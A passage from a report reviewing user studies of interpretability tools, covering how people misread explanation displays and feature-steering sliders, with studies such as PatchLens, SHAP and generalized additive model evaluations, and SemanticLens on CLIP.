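In the PatchLens group, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of 29 in the other group. Many borrowed a question form from the guided activity and filled in their own content, such as one person who replaced a favourite colour with a favourite pet. Every unit of the activity suggested that participants try a prompt of their own, so the result may owe as much to the activity as to the grid. But both programs accepted any text, so the result still contradicts an assumption behind general-purpose tools, that people will explore once the software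 lets them enter anything.

PatchLens users also reported slightly lower mental demand than the other group, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared to 8. About a third of PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface, while only a tenth of the other group did. The other group complained more often about jargon. The average usability score was 59.1, still below the benchmark.

Lincroft and colleagues treat the workshop as evidence of where the design problems lie, not as an evaluation of a tool. It was small and exploratory, and its participants all came from one discipline and used a notebook instead of a graphical interface. The pilot drew on the same summer school, so the people who shaped the goals came from a different population than those who tested the result. The comparison measured knowledge only once, immediately after use, so it can't show whether anyone later remembered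 the material or used a chatbot differently.

### When people misread the display

Published task lists usually treat a task as supported once the program displays the relevant information. The best-known evidence against this assumption comes from *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), which did not concern language models. Its participants were data scientists who used two explanation tools. One was an implementation of generalized additive models, which add up a separate effect for each input. The other was SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs.

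Kaur and colleagues watched and questioned 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. They were trained people, much like the practitioners other designers write task lists for. We can't infer from this how often analysts misread attribution graphs, but it gives designers good reason to check whether people understand a display before counting its task as done.

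A year later, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reported interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners as they used another explanation tool. Most could answer questions with it despite struggling with background concepts, and even experienced practitioners needed a good tutorial. Participants often used all the forms of explanation it offered and asked to switch between them, although the researchers had expected them to prefer one. This supports the Language Interpretability Tool's design, which offers many displays that people can combine.

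*XALIGN* (2026) describes a more recent tool that is also not for language models. All participants said the tool showed which inputs were important, but that it was harder to understand why the model had made a particular prediction. The Language Interpretability Tool's J3, which covers explaining one example, relies partly on salience maps of this kind. If that tool's users have the same difficulty, they can produce a salience map for an example without learning why the model made its prediction.

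### Eight engineers and a slider

*From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) studies a tool more like the feature explorers. In sessions of about 40 minutes, eight machine-learning researchers and engineers thought aloud while using SemanticLens, a program that applies sparse autoencoders to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Participants looked for the causes of two known faults in CLIP. It can identify an object by a word written on it instead of by the object itself, and it tends to predict lower-status jobs for women. Participants first saw only the features that contributed to each prediction, and then received a slider for changing a feature's strength.

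All eight tested a possible cause by moving the slider, and all eight corrected both faults. This supports the intervention tasks in Seq2Seq-Vis and ConceptViz, though people who have just been given a slider will naturally try it. Seven turned suspicious features down, and only two turned helpful ones up. Labarta and colleagues suspect the interface encouraged this, because it ranked features by their contribution to the wrong answer.

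ConceptViz's three stages are designed for an analyst who interprets a feature before testing it. Two of the eight participants instead moved sliders without first stating a hypothesis. One of them fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without recognizing the problem or the feature responsible, which a usage log would still record as a successful intervention.

The slider multiplies a feature's activation by 1 + m, where m runs from −1 to 1. An activation of 4 becomes 0 at one end and 8 at the other. Only one participant understood this. Four thought they were adjusting the model's weights, and another thought they were training it further. Seven had never steered a model before, so people with more experience might do better. Even so, the study contradicts the assumption that experts will understand a control because they can see its effect.

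Three participants warned that correcting one prediction doesn't show that the correction holds elsewhere. The philosophy students had trouble with the same step, so it may be hard for trained people too. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that both faults were easy to spot in the images. One participant asked for a problem they could not have solved without the tool.

### The missing study of experts

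At least one other project studied users before designing anything. *Interpretative Interfaces* (Benabdallah, 2026) reports two months of ethnographic research into how scientists read with the help of AI. Benabdallah is now building a prototype that lets people without technical training follow a word through GPT-2's layers and annotate what they see. She describes almost nothing of what the scientists did and justifies the design mainly with the history of books and theories of reading, so readers can't trace the prototype to an observation, as they can most of PatchLens's challenges. She has not yet evaluated the prototype but plans workshops with scientists, educators and artists.

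Surveys and interviews reach more experienced people. Of the 43 researchers and practitioners who answered a survey for *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, nine used only models that a person can interpret directly. They had avoided the situation that task lists start from, in which an analyst has to explain an opaque model. People who study large language models seldom have that choice. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), which is closer to the subject of this report, interviewers asked people in industry and academia which explanation methods they used and what problems they met. The answers can show whether a method is in demand, but not whether a task list describes the steps people take.

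No published study seems to have observed expert users of language-model interpretability tools doing their own work. The closest examples are the sessions in which researchers tried DECODE and SAEfarer, but the tools' designers arranged those sessions. "Expert" can also be a loose label in these evaluations. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool for explaining language models by scoring parts of the input, and its user study included six experts who had worked with machine learning but had never used that kind of explanation.

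Three of the researchers behind PatchLens and a colleague have planned an interview study. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) invites interpretability researchers, and researchers from other fields, to describe their projects, techniques and difficulties. Each interview takes 15 to 30 minutes, which is enough to learn where someone gets stuck but probably too short to reconstruct the hours a researcher spends on a single attribution graph. No results seem to have appeared so far.
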